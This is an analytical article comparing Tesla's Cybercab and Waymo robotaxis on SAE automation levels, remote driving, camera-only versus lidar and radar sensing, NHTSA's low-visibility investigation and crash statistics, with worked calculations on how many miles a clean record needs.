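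Levin reported that Cybercabs sold to individuals will work only in certain geofenced zones, areas with a boundary set in software, much like the taxi service. An owner could not take the car to a town outside the zone, even though Tesla would have no taxi business there. This makes it harder to explain the boundaries by the economics of running taxis.

The highway limit may not last. Tesla's rider guide already covers stops on a highway, and Modern Robotics published a photograph of a Cybercab on Interstate 280 near Palo Alto, California, taken on 19 September, five days after Lambert's article. The photograph does not show whether the software was driving without help, and Tesla had no permit for driverless service in California. Tesla was probably testing the car, which suggests that it wants to add highways but not that passengers can use them yet.

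A Level 5 car must also be able to drive in any weather that a typical driver could reasonably handle, including ordinary snow. The Cybercab has carried the public only in Texas, and only since September. It may cope well with a Minnesota winter, but Tesla has not yet offered public rides in those conditions.

Tesla and Waymo both run Level 4 services, so the size of each company's domain matters more to their contest than the level. Domains can also shrink, as Waymo's did when its driverless freeway rides stopped in November. If Tesla's software adapts to new places as easily as its supporters expect, the list of roads and cities where the Cybercab can drive should grow quickly over the next year or two. That growth would be much better evidence for their view than a claim about levels.

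### Help from people outside the car

When a driverless car gets stuck, remote staff may have to help, which they can do in two quite different ways.

One way to help a driverless car remotely is to give advice while the system goes on driving. SAE gives the example of a car that meets unexpected roadworks and cannot see a way past. A member of staff sends it a new path, which the system then follows by itself. In another example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and someone looking through its cameras sees that it is an empty bag and tells the system to carry on. The other way is remote driving, in which a person at a distance steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. People often call both remote assistance, but SAE reserves that term for advice and does not count remote driving as automation. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists clearer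 terms for remote support among the main changes in the 2021 edition.

Tesla uses remote driving, at least for cars that are stuck. At the December meeting Musk said that when a Cybercab gets into difficulty, staff connect to it and drive it like a radio-controlled car. He was explaining why Tesla has been slow to sell the Cybercab. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner can't easily take over and free it, and he thought letting everybody on the internet drive one remotely would be dangerous. Tesla is working on tools that would let owners free their own cars.

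At Tesla's shareholder meeting in June 2024, an investor asked how the company would intervene in a car with no steering wheel. Musk answered that it could probably control the car remotely (Teslarati, 2024). In 2025, Fortune reported, Tesla's finance chief said that the robotaxi service would have a "remote support" team, as Waymo did, to help cars that were blocking traffic or could not determine how to proceed. Musk has now confirmed that Tesla's staff sometimes drive the cars themselves.

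Remote help can affect the Cybercab's level, depending on when the person steps in. In SAE's example, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself at the side of the road, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard. The vehicle is still Level 4 because it reached safety without help. A car that relies on a remote person to reach safety, even occasionally, is Level 3.

Musk was talking about cars that are already stuck, which fits Level 4 as long as they are stuck somewhere reasonably safe. A car stopped across a railway line can't wait a few minutes for a remote driver, as it could in a quiet side street. That is a good reason for Tesla to keep its cars away from level crossings, as the Austin riders believe it does.

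Remote driving is harder to reconcile with Level 5. When an employee uses the car's cameras to drive it out of trouble, a person has driven where the system could not. SAE would not deny a car Level 5 over one awkward road, but Tesla keeps a team ready for these rescues, and Musk cited the need for them as a reason to delay sales, so he evidently does not consider them rare exceptions.

According to Waymo's 2024 account, its remote staff answer questions from the car and can suggest a lane or a path, but the software decides what to do with the suggestion and keeps driving. Tesla's staff, by contrast, both give support and take control when necessary.

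This alone does not show that Waymo's software is better. Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels, so if advice fails, the company can send someone to drive the car away. Tesla cannot do that with a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. This makes remote driving far more useful, but it also makes the car more dependent on a working data connection when something goes wrong. Comparing the software would require knowing how many miles each company's cars drive between requests for help, and how long passengers and other traffic then wait.

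### The case for calling it Level 5

Lowe was writing for a consumer magazine, where a looser use of the term is somewhat defensible. Levels 4 and 5 are the same to a passenger, because no one aboard has to watch the road or take over at either level. Someone who rides across Austin in a Cybercab gets what people have long imagined a fully self-driving car would be like, and would notice the boundary of the service area only if they wanted to cross it.

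A more serious argument for Level 5 rests on Tesla's intentions, because SAE assigns levels by design rather than by performance on a particular day. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it and sometimes has to intervene. Tesla designed FSD as a general system, without the detailed maps that Waymo uses, and its customers already use the supervised version far from Austin. On this view, the Cybercab is a Level 5 car whose use Tesla is restricting until it has gathered enough evidence to relax the limits.

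This is the best case for Lowe's claim, but supervised driving far from Austin is weak evidence of what the car could do there unsupervised. The argument also confuses what Tesla hopes the software will become with what it designed the present car to do. Tesla itself labels the present car Level 4, and it can't be between Levels 4 and 5 because SAE does not allow fractional levels such as 4.7.

The everyday meaning of "Level 5" also weakens Lowe's prediction, because if the term just means that nobody in the car has to drive, Waymo's taxis have qualified since 2020 and Tesla has no lead. The Cybercab does not yet meet the strict definition. If it did, Tesla would have an enormous lead, because a car that could drive anywhere would not have to be launched city by city.

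## Whether cameras alone are enough

Tesla removed the front radar from its new cars in May 2021 and dropped the short-range ultrasonic sensors the next year, so the cars now rely only on cameras to detect what is around them. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), some Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of removing the radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. The Cybercab also relies on cameras alone, and how quickly it can move onto highways or into snowy cities depends partly on whether Musk was right that they are enough.

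### How a Tesla gets from video to steering

The Cybercab runs on the same neural networks as Tesla's other cars, Elluswamy (2025) told a computer-vision workshop in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. The cars' cameras film in every direction at 5 megapixels and 36 frames a second. One large network takes in this video along with the route, the car's speed and steering, and sound. It uses roughly the last 30 seconds, because right of way at a four-way stop depends on which car arrived first. It then outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking, and repeats the process with the next frames.

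Elluswamy puts the input at about two billion tokens, the small pieces a network divides its input into. A viewer's notes on the slides, also titled *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, show the calculation: seven cameras × 36 frames a second × 5 million pixels × 30 seconds, divided by 25 because each token covers 5 by 5 pixels. The result is 1.5 billion tokens, or 1.7 billion for a car with eight cameras, so Elluswamy's figure is rounded up.

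Because the network takes in so much input and outputs only two numbers, it can easily learn to produce them for the wrong reasons. For example, it might learn to brake for a billboard that happened to appear in clips where drivers braked because the car in front was signalling a turn. Tesla tries to prevent this by training the network on a large and varied supply of video of people driving. Its customers' cars do about 500 years of driving a day, far more than the company could store, and most of it is dull. Software in the cars therefore looks for unusual moments, such as when a fire engine crosses the road or the network's prediction differs from what happens next.

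In one highway clip that Elluswamy showed, a car ahead began to spin, and the Tesla braked firmly before the other car hit the barrier. The network had apparently learned what the start of a crash looks like. But Tesla chose the clip, and a single good reaction is little help in estimating how often the system would miss a developing crash.

Engineers can also have the network output a 3D reconstruction of its surroundings. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) demonstrated a version of Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene in 3D from soft-edged blobs. The usual method can take 30 minutes for a short clip, while Tesla's takes a few hundred milliseconds. Producing these reconstructions during training helps the network learn which pixels belong to which vehicle. While the car is driving, the network can skip this step and output steering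 directly.

Tesla tests a new version of its driving network by connecting it to a second network that acts as a simulator, trained on recorded drives to predict what the cameras will see after each movement of the steering or pedals. The driving network chooses an action, the simulator generates the next frames for all eight cameras, and the driving network responds to them. In one example, engineers replayed a scene in which an older version had passed too close to a pedestrian, to check that the new version steered away sooner. They can also add a car that cuts in. But the simulator has to learn what dust or glare looks like from real recordings, so it is a weaker test of conditions that Tesla's cars have rarely filmed.

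The driving network has to run on a computer inside the car, and a new set of frames arrives every 28 milliseconds. Elluswamy gives this as one reason to use a single network, because each pass through it takes a predictable time, whereas a program with many branches might take longer when traffic gets complicated.

### How Waymo combines its sensors

Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. *Architecture Overview*, an unofficial study guide, lists four lidars and six radars alongside 17-megapixel cameras. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what happens to the data from these sensors.

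Two networks process the scene in parallel. The faster one, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time to identify and locate objects around the car. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, it matches each lidar distance to the corresponding pixels in the camera image, which places objects precisely in three dimensions. Dolgov told the newsletter that the encoder has to be quick and accurate for situations where "milliseconds really matter", such as when something appears from behind a parked car.

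The slower network is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets rare situations from camera images. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so the first network detects room to pass, but the slower one can suggest turning round.

A third component, the world decoder, uses the results from both to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map of the road and propose a path. Waymo's cars already use maps prepared in advance, but a fresh one should help where roadworks have changed the street. The proposed path then goes to Waymo's separate safety system.

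The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller models that imitate them and respond quickly enough for driving. Like Tesla, Waymo tests the smaller models in a simulator. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, generates lidar data as well as video because Waymo's cars rely on both lidar and cameras.

The two designs have a lot in common. A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows Waymo's model taking in sensor data and producing driving actions. During training, corrections pass back from the decoder through both networks that feed it, so the whole model learns together, much as Tesla's does. Understanding AI argues that if Waymo deleted the sensor fusion encoder, its system would be very similar to Tesla's. Waymo could do that whenever it decided the encoder was no longer useful, while Tesla would have to put new hardware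 in its cars to add one.

### Measuring distance

Lidar calculates distance from the timing of a laser echo using d = ct/2, where d is the distance, c the speed of light and t the light's round-trip time. An echo from a wall 200 metres away arrives after about 1.3 microseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres, however far away the wall is. A distant or dark object, though, may return too little light to detect.

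Radar does the same with radio waves. Its image is coarser than lidar's, but it measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. Its waves are millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog that scatters visible light and a lidar's laser.

A camera records only the direction that light came from, so software has to work out the distance. The simplest way is to compare two cameras. Hold up a finger and close each eye in turn, and the finger jumps against the background; the further away it is, the less it jumps. For two cameras a distance b apart, with a focal length of f pixels, an object at distance z shifts by f × b / z pixels between the two pictures. If the software misjudges that shift by e pixels, the error in the distance is about

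z² × e / (f × b)

If two cameras are 0.2 metres apart and have a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their images. A matching error of a quarter of a pixel then makes the distance estimate wrong by 0.25 metres. At 100 metres the shift is only 4 pixels, and the same matching error makes the estimate wrong by 6.25 metres, which is 25 times the error at five times the distance.

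This is the geometry of a pair of cameras, not a measurement of Tesla's error. Tesla's network learns distance from many cues, including the known size of cars, the point where tyres meet the road, and how objects shift and grow in the image as the car moves. Moving a camera sideways gives a second viewpoint, much like adding a second camera, but as Elluswamy pointed out, cars mostly drive straight ahead, so they get little of this benefit.

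Exact distance also matters less than the formula suggests. A car at 60 miles an hour that reacts in half a second and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 65 metres to stop. If it estimates that a stationary truck 100 metres ahead is 94 metres away, it still has plenty of room. It can also detect that it is closing fast without measuring the distance. If the truck's image grows by 10% in half a second, the car will reach it about five seconds later at that speed, however far away it is. In clear weather, then, errors in estimating distance are a modest handicap for Tesla, and much less dangerous than failing to detect the truck at all.

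### The arguments for leaving sensors out

Musk's best-known argument is that people drive by sight, so a car with good enough software should be able to as well. That answers anyone who thinks driving with cameras is impossible. But people also crash in fog and low sun, and a dazzled driver can at least squint, lower the visor or move their head. Darkness is less of a problem than it sounds because headlights deal with much of it, though lidar supplies its own light and could detect a pedestrian the headlights don't reach.

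A camera-only car can be safe in fog without seeing through it, as long as it recognises that it can't see and slows down or stops somewhere safe. By the same braking assumptions, a car that can see only 30 metres should be driving at less than 40 miles an hour. So cameras might be enough for a safe taxi but not for one that keeps running on every foggy morning, which matters because Tesla needs its cars to earn money.

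The second argument is that sensors can contradict each other. In messages to Electrek's editor, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", meaning that the harm from ordinary radar's false readings outweighed the benefit of its true ones. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show an empty road, the car has to either brake, possibly for nothing, or ignore a reading that may be right.

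Suppose that in bad glare the cameras miss a stopped car once in 1,000 times, and a radar misses it once in 100. If the two fail independently, both will miss it only once in 100,000 times. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle gets the full benefit, but it also brakes for nearly every false alarm from either one. Musk is right that this is a drawback, and sudden braking on a highway is dangerous. Sensor failures are also only partly independent, since thick fog weakens both cameras and lidar.

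The trade-off was worse when programmers had to write rules for which sensor to trust. Waymo's encoder learns this from data and can use earlier readings of a scene as well as the current one, so a brief false echo doesn't have to make the car brake. Tesla prefers learning to handwritten rules everywhere else, so it seems well placed to do the same.

In the same messages, Musk also conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor pointed him to some that did, and Musk did not reply to that part. His argument was therefore about the radar available to Tesla at the time, and Electrek says high-resolution radar is now common.

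The remaining arguments for using only cameras are practical. Camera-only cars are cheaper, and Tesla can train its taxis on video from its customers' cars. More data should help with rare but visible events, like the spinning car, and can be used to train a network to recognise a dust cloud and slow down. But no amount of data can reveal a vehicle that the dust has hidden from every camera.

### Tests with and without the extra sensors

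Waymo has tried driving from cameras in research. Its EMMA model takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent movements, and produces the points the car should drive through (Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*). Understanding AI reports that Waymo's researchers saw its poor spatial reasoning and excessive computing needs as obstacles to using it on the road. Dolgov called models of this type "wildly inadequate" for safe autonomy at scale.

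EMMA's weaknesses may not count for much against Tesla, because EMMA differs from Waymo's taxis in design as well as sensors, and missing lidar may not be the main cause. EMMA also dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Thirumalai's tests with sensors removed are more relevant, though they examined visibility rather than safety.

A fair comparison would require training one system with all the sensors and another with cameras alone, then running both over the same drives and counting the vehicles and pedestrians each missed. It would also need separate results for fog, glare and darkness, because thousands of hours of clear weather would hide the difference. Tesla may have comparable data, since in 2021 it built the same car models first with radar and then without. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked the company for any tests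 in poor visibility that it had run before or after the switch.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's request is part of an investigation into whether FSD detects when its cameras' visibility is poor. The agency began it in October 2024 with a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of 2.4 million Teslas. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency has to take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026) in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

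The case rests on nine crashes. One killed a pedestrian in November 2023, and another person was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions impairing its cameras or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

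Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is a useful improvement, but Tesla didn't identify a likely benefit in the other six.

NHTSA thinks there could have been more than nine crashes among the 3.2 million cars, because limits in Tesla's data made it hard to find every crash with FSD running. It is also examining six more recent incidents. Nobody can calculate the risk from this count without knowing how far these cars drove in fog, dust or glare. But the crashes do show that FSD can keep driving when its cameras can't see well enough, and that the driver can find out too late.

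In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system. Electrek's editor thinks it "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar detected things that cameras missed. That is a reasonable guess from the title and the agency's description, but the document isn't public, and it could concern a narrow problem that Tesla has since fixed.

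NHTSA's other requests are less dramatic but may prove more useful. The agency asks how far away Tesla's sensors can detect and identify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. Reducing false alarms can make a system miss more obstacles, the same trade-off Musk raised about radar.

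The agency also asks about "direct photon count", a camera improvement that Tesla has presented as a solution to glare. It is meant to give the network the camera chip's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. This could recover detail that processing throws away, but not light blocked by dust or detail from a part of the chip overwhelmed by the sun.

Tesla has claimed much more in public than its engineering record supports. The letter cites a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". The SAE standard allows even a Level 5 car to pull over in such a storm. Musk has also written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

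Tesla had until 12 August to answer. Condon reported in September that the investigation was still open, and by early December there was no sign of a recall over low visibility.

### From supervised cars to the Cybercab

The investigation covers the supervised versions of FSD in the Model S, 3, X and Y and the Cybertruck, but not the Cybercab. The Cybercab's cameras have the same physical limits, though, and Elluswamy says it uses the same neural networks. If a low sun washes out a Model Y's image of the car ahead, the same could happen in the Cybercab.

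The crashes don't show how often the taxis would fail. At least one happened in 2023, on much older software, and Tesla can keep its taxis off fast roads or take them out of service when fog is forecast, which it can't do with customers' cars. But crash reports from supervised driving leave out some of the failures that matter most to a taxi. When a customer sees a hazard through the glare and brakes, there is no crash to report, and a Cybercab has no driver to step in this way.

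The remedy would also have to differ. NHTSA defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. An earlier and louder alert might be enough in a Model Y, but a Cybercab has no driver to warn, so it has to detect the problem sooner and handle it alone.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), sent in May before the robotaxi service began, the agency asked how Tesla would keep its taxis safe in glare, fog, dust, rain and snow. It also asked whether the plan would change if these conditions appeared partway through a ride, which is the harder case for a car with only cameras. Tesla can refuse a booking when the street is already foggy, but a Cybercab that drives into a dust cloud has to use cameras obscured by the dust to find somewhere safe to stop.

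## What the crash records show

Waymo's taxis have driven enough miles to show how they compare with human drivers in most kinds of crash. Tesla's record is much shorter, and outsiders have to piece it together from sources that don't fully agree. The argument about sensors would matter less if both companies' taxis had driven far enough for their crashes to be compared directly.

### Where the figures come from

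Tesla and Waymo must both report crashes involving their automated driving systems to NHTSA under its Standing General Order 2021-01. Waymo says this includes any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or property damage, so the reports contain many scrapes that a driver wouldn't report to the police. Companies have one or five days to report a crash after learning of it, depending on the crash.

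Each report gives the worst injury, whether an airbag went off, and a written account of what happened. It doesn't include the fleet's mileage, so nobody can work out a crash rate unless the company provides that figure. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential. Electrek found that Tesla had withheld all of its written accounts in early 2026, while Waymo's were public. Tesla's accounts seem to have become available by May, when BASENOR, a seller of Tesla accessories, welcomed the extra detail in a blog post titled *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*.

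Waymo's quarterly Safety Impact data combine its federal crash reports with its mileage. Researchers can download both, including each report's number, and check the counts. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so a crash would not count if a Waymo made another driver swerve into a wall. It also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked and waiting for work. Police statistics leave out such vehicles too, so this second exclusion keeps the comparison with human drivers fair.

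Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi company counts only its own cars, so the second figure is the right comparison.
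3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates never reach the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.

Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October 2026 and, according to Lambert, updates it weekly. A machine-written brief on the Chinese news site DoNews gives the main figures. By 18 October the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) without an injury, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

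Those estimates work out at about 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmarks for Austin are higher, at 3.25 and 2.32, so Tesla does not seem to have chosen an unusually dangerous set of human drivers for comparison. However, its taxis run only from 6 a.m. to midnight, and people generally crash more often late at night. If Tesla's benchmark includes driving between midnight and 6 a.m., it somewhat overstates the human crash rate for the hours when the taxis run.

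Tesla also publishes safety figures for owners who use the supervised version of FSD. It calculates the human baseline for comparison from national mileage and the number of vehicles in collisions. Because the figures cover supervised driving, they are weak evidence of how safe the taxis are.

### Waymo against human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. Its cars had far fewer crashes than the benchmark at every level of severity:

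| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as known. They may differ slightly from the error bars on Waymo's charts. The interval in the first row is the widest because it is based on only three serious crashes, but luck cannot plausibly explain a gap between 3 and 58. The count of three could be a little low, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police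 report.

The advantage varies by city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. It varies even more by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. The gap was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

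The most recent of the three peer-reviewed papers behind these methods, by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million rider-only miles. The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types and compared each with a human benchmark for the same areas. Waymo reports that they found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo has since driven almost five times as far, and the reductions are now 93%, 86% and 96%, which suggests that the early results were not luck.

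The paper is Waymo's own research, and in March 2026 Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates considered the company's data incomplete. The correction for unreported injuries is an obvious possible source of bias in Waymo's favor, because it applies a national estimate to a handful of cities. But removing it would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

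A harder problem is choosing which human drivers to compare with Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars with few safety features. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be much harder to beat, and perhaps so would the professional drivers whom robotaxis most directly replace. Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". That is fair if the equivalent is a careful Uber driver on the same route at the same hour, but there is now very good evidence that replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries in these cities.

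Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also saw the data as limited because Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and because the worst crashes are rare. Results from those roads don't necessarily apply to other kinds of road. Freeways are the clearest example, since Waymo's benchmark excludes them.

### Tesla's crashes with a monitor aboard

Tesla's early crash figures looked much worse than those of human drivers. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted the crashes Tesla had reported since the service began, when its cars still carried safety monitors. Fortune (2026) compared the 14 crashes with an estimated 800,000 miles of driving, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figure for minor collisions, an average driver would have had about four crashes in 800,000 miles. By NHTSA's figure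 of one crash every 500,000 miles, the driver would have had 1.6, and Fortune concluded that the taxis crashed at eight times the human rate.

The comparison behind "eight times" is unfair to Tesla in two ways. First, it counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle every 304,000. Second, the human figure includes only crashes reported to police, and NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Adjusting roughly for that brings the human figure down to about one crashed vehicle every 120,000 miles.

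On this basis, Tesla's taxis crashed about twice as often as human drivers. That comparison may be too harsh, because the federal reports include contact so slight that many people would drive on. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. Still, Tesla's taxis had employees aboard to prevent crashes, so they should have crashed less often than the average human driver, and there is no sign that they did.

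### Tesla's driverless crashes

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), the analyst Brad Munchen, who writes as Motorhead, separated Tesla's federal crash reports by whether a monitor was aboard. Between July 2025 and September 2026, Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. The fleet had driven nearly two million driverless miles by the end of September, so it had about one driverless crash every 80,000 miles. That is slightly better than the early rate for cars with monitors, though the difference could be due to chance.

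Waymo's rate of minor crashes may be similar to Tesla's. Motorhead counted more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox together since 2021. That is about ten for every million rider-only miles Waymo has driven, compared with twelve for Tesla. The comparison is very rough because some of those reports involve Zoox or test cars with a driver. Still, it suggests that minor crashes are not the main difference between the two companies.

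Motorhead emphasised that Tesla's driverless crashes surged, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the taxis were also driving much further. In late July Tesla was celebrating 380,000 driverless miles. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4*, reported that Elluswamy announced the millionth at the launch event on 3 September. Set against those distances, the crashes became less frequent:

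| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Approximate miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 9 | 380,000 | 24 |
| August | 9 | 620,000 | 15 |
| September | 6 | just under 1 million | 6 |

The periods do not match exactly, and late reports could still raise the September figure. Even so, the numbers do not support the claim that Tesla's taxis were becoming less safe. Motorhead's headline also covers supervised FSD, for which airbag crashes on city streets rose by 186% in a year. Some of that increase will be due to more driving.

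In July, Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quoted Elluswamy presenting the record as proof that cameras are enough for safe autonomy. Yet by Motorhead's count, Tesla had reported nine driverless crashes by the end of that month. They may all have been trivial, but "notable" is vague. The record is also far too short to prove Elluswamy's claim. By Tesla's own benchmark, human drivers would average only about one injury crash in 380,000 miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

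The October report is more specific, but it seems to conflict with the federal data. Tesla reported no injuries through 18 October, but Motorhead found a driverless crash from August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla supplied both sets of figures. Perhaps its weekly report covers only the passenger service while the federal reports also include test drives, or perhaps Tesla leaves out some crashes by a rule of its own. Until Tesla explains the difference, its claim of zero injuries deserves some suspicion.

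An employee was driving the car remotely in three of the driverless crashes and two earlier ones. In four of these five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no crashes involving a remote driver in the Waymo and Zoox reports. Tesla told NHTSA each time that its automated system was engaged, and in two reports it mentioned the remote driver only in the written account. These crashes are weak evidence of how well the software drives, but they count towards the safety of the service because a passenger is just as exposed when a remote employee hits something.

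### The Cybercab's own crashes

Two months after the Cybercab's launch, Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the car had crashed eight times. That total covers both taxi rides and testing by a small fleet. According to Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the crashes happened in driverless service, each with the car moving at about five miles an hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver aboard.

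Motorhead may have counted one of the test crashes as driverless because the car was a Cybercab. That could explain the dispute about Tesla's injury record, but it is only a guess.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for the Cybercab from its four service crashes, because Tesla's announced mileage totals combine it with the Model Y. Bumps at walking pace suggest trouble with parking, pulling out or squeezing past things, which is very different from the failures in glare and dust that worry NHTSA. But the Cybercab has been in service for only three months, and four mild crashes cannot show how it would behave in a severe one.

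### How many miles are enough

Some simple mathematics shows what a clean record can prove. Suppose a fleet has crashes of some kind at a true rate of r per mile, and that they happen independently. The chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

If a fleet averages r crashes of a given kind per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when rn is almost exactly 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without such a crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

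About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no worse, it would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 miles, or 250 million, without a death. If the national rate fell to 1.1, the requirement would rise to about 273 million. Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet can prove itself on them much sooner. Using Waymo's human benchmarks for Austin, the requirements are:

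| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.25 | 0.9 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 2.32 | 1.3 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Death (national average) | 0.012 | 250 million |

Waymo passed the first three distances long ago. It has had crashes in all three categories, so the rule of three does not apply to them, but the intervals given earlier serve the same purpose. The evidence on deaths is less certain. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles would be just enough if nobody had died, but its most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect standard for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Waymo's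 low rate of serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, but its data on deaths alone are not yet enough to be conclusive.

Tesla's 3.1 million miles are enough to compare its rates of injury and airbag crashes with those of human drivers. If human drivers would have had four airbag crashes over that distance, the chance of having none by luck is about 2%. If they would have had nine injury crashes, the chance of having none is about 1 in 8,000. Even if Motorhead is right that Tesla had one injury crash, the chance of a human fleet doing that well is only about 1 in 800. The dispute over that crash therefore matters more for Tesla's credibility than for the estimate. Either way, Tesla's driverless taxis probably injure people less often than average drivers do.

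That result is better than Tesla's critics tend to admit, but it applies only to the places, hours and roads that Tesla chose. A service that avoids highways, closes at midnight and keeps away from difficult crossings should have fewer injuries than the average driver, who can't avoid those conditions.

Tesla's crash record also doesn't show whether it is as safe as Waymo, because a few million miles are too few to distinguish two services that are both much better than the average driver. At Waymo's rate, Tesla's fleet would have had about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, with about a one in eight chance of having none. If Tesla had no injury crashes, its true rate could still be up to 1.4 times Waymo's, and if it had one, up to 2.3 times. Its true rate could also be lower than Waymo's.

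Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles to show much about their rate of serious injuries and deaths. A fleet that has gone 3.1 million miles without a death could still have a death rate 80 times the national average. Nobody thinks Tesla's rate is anywhere near that high, but that belief comes from what people know about the cars and the speeds they drive at, not from the death record.

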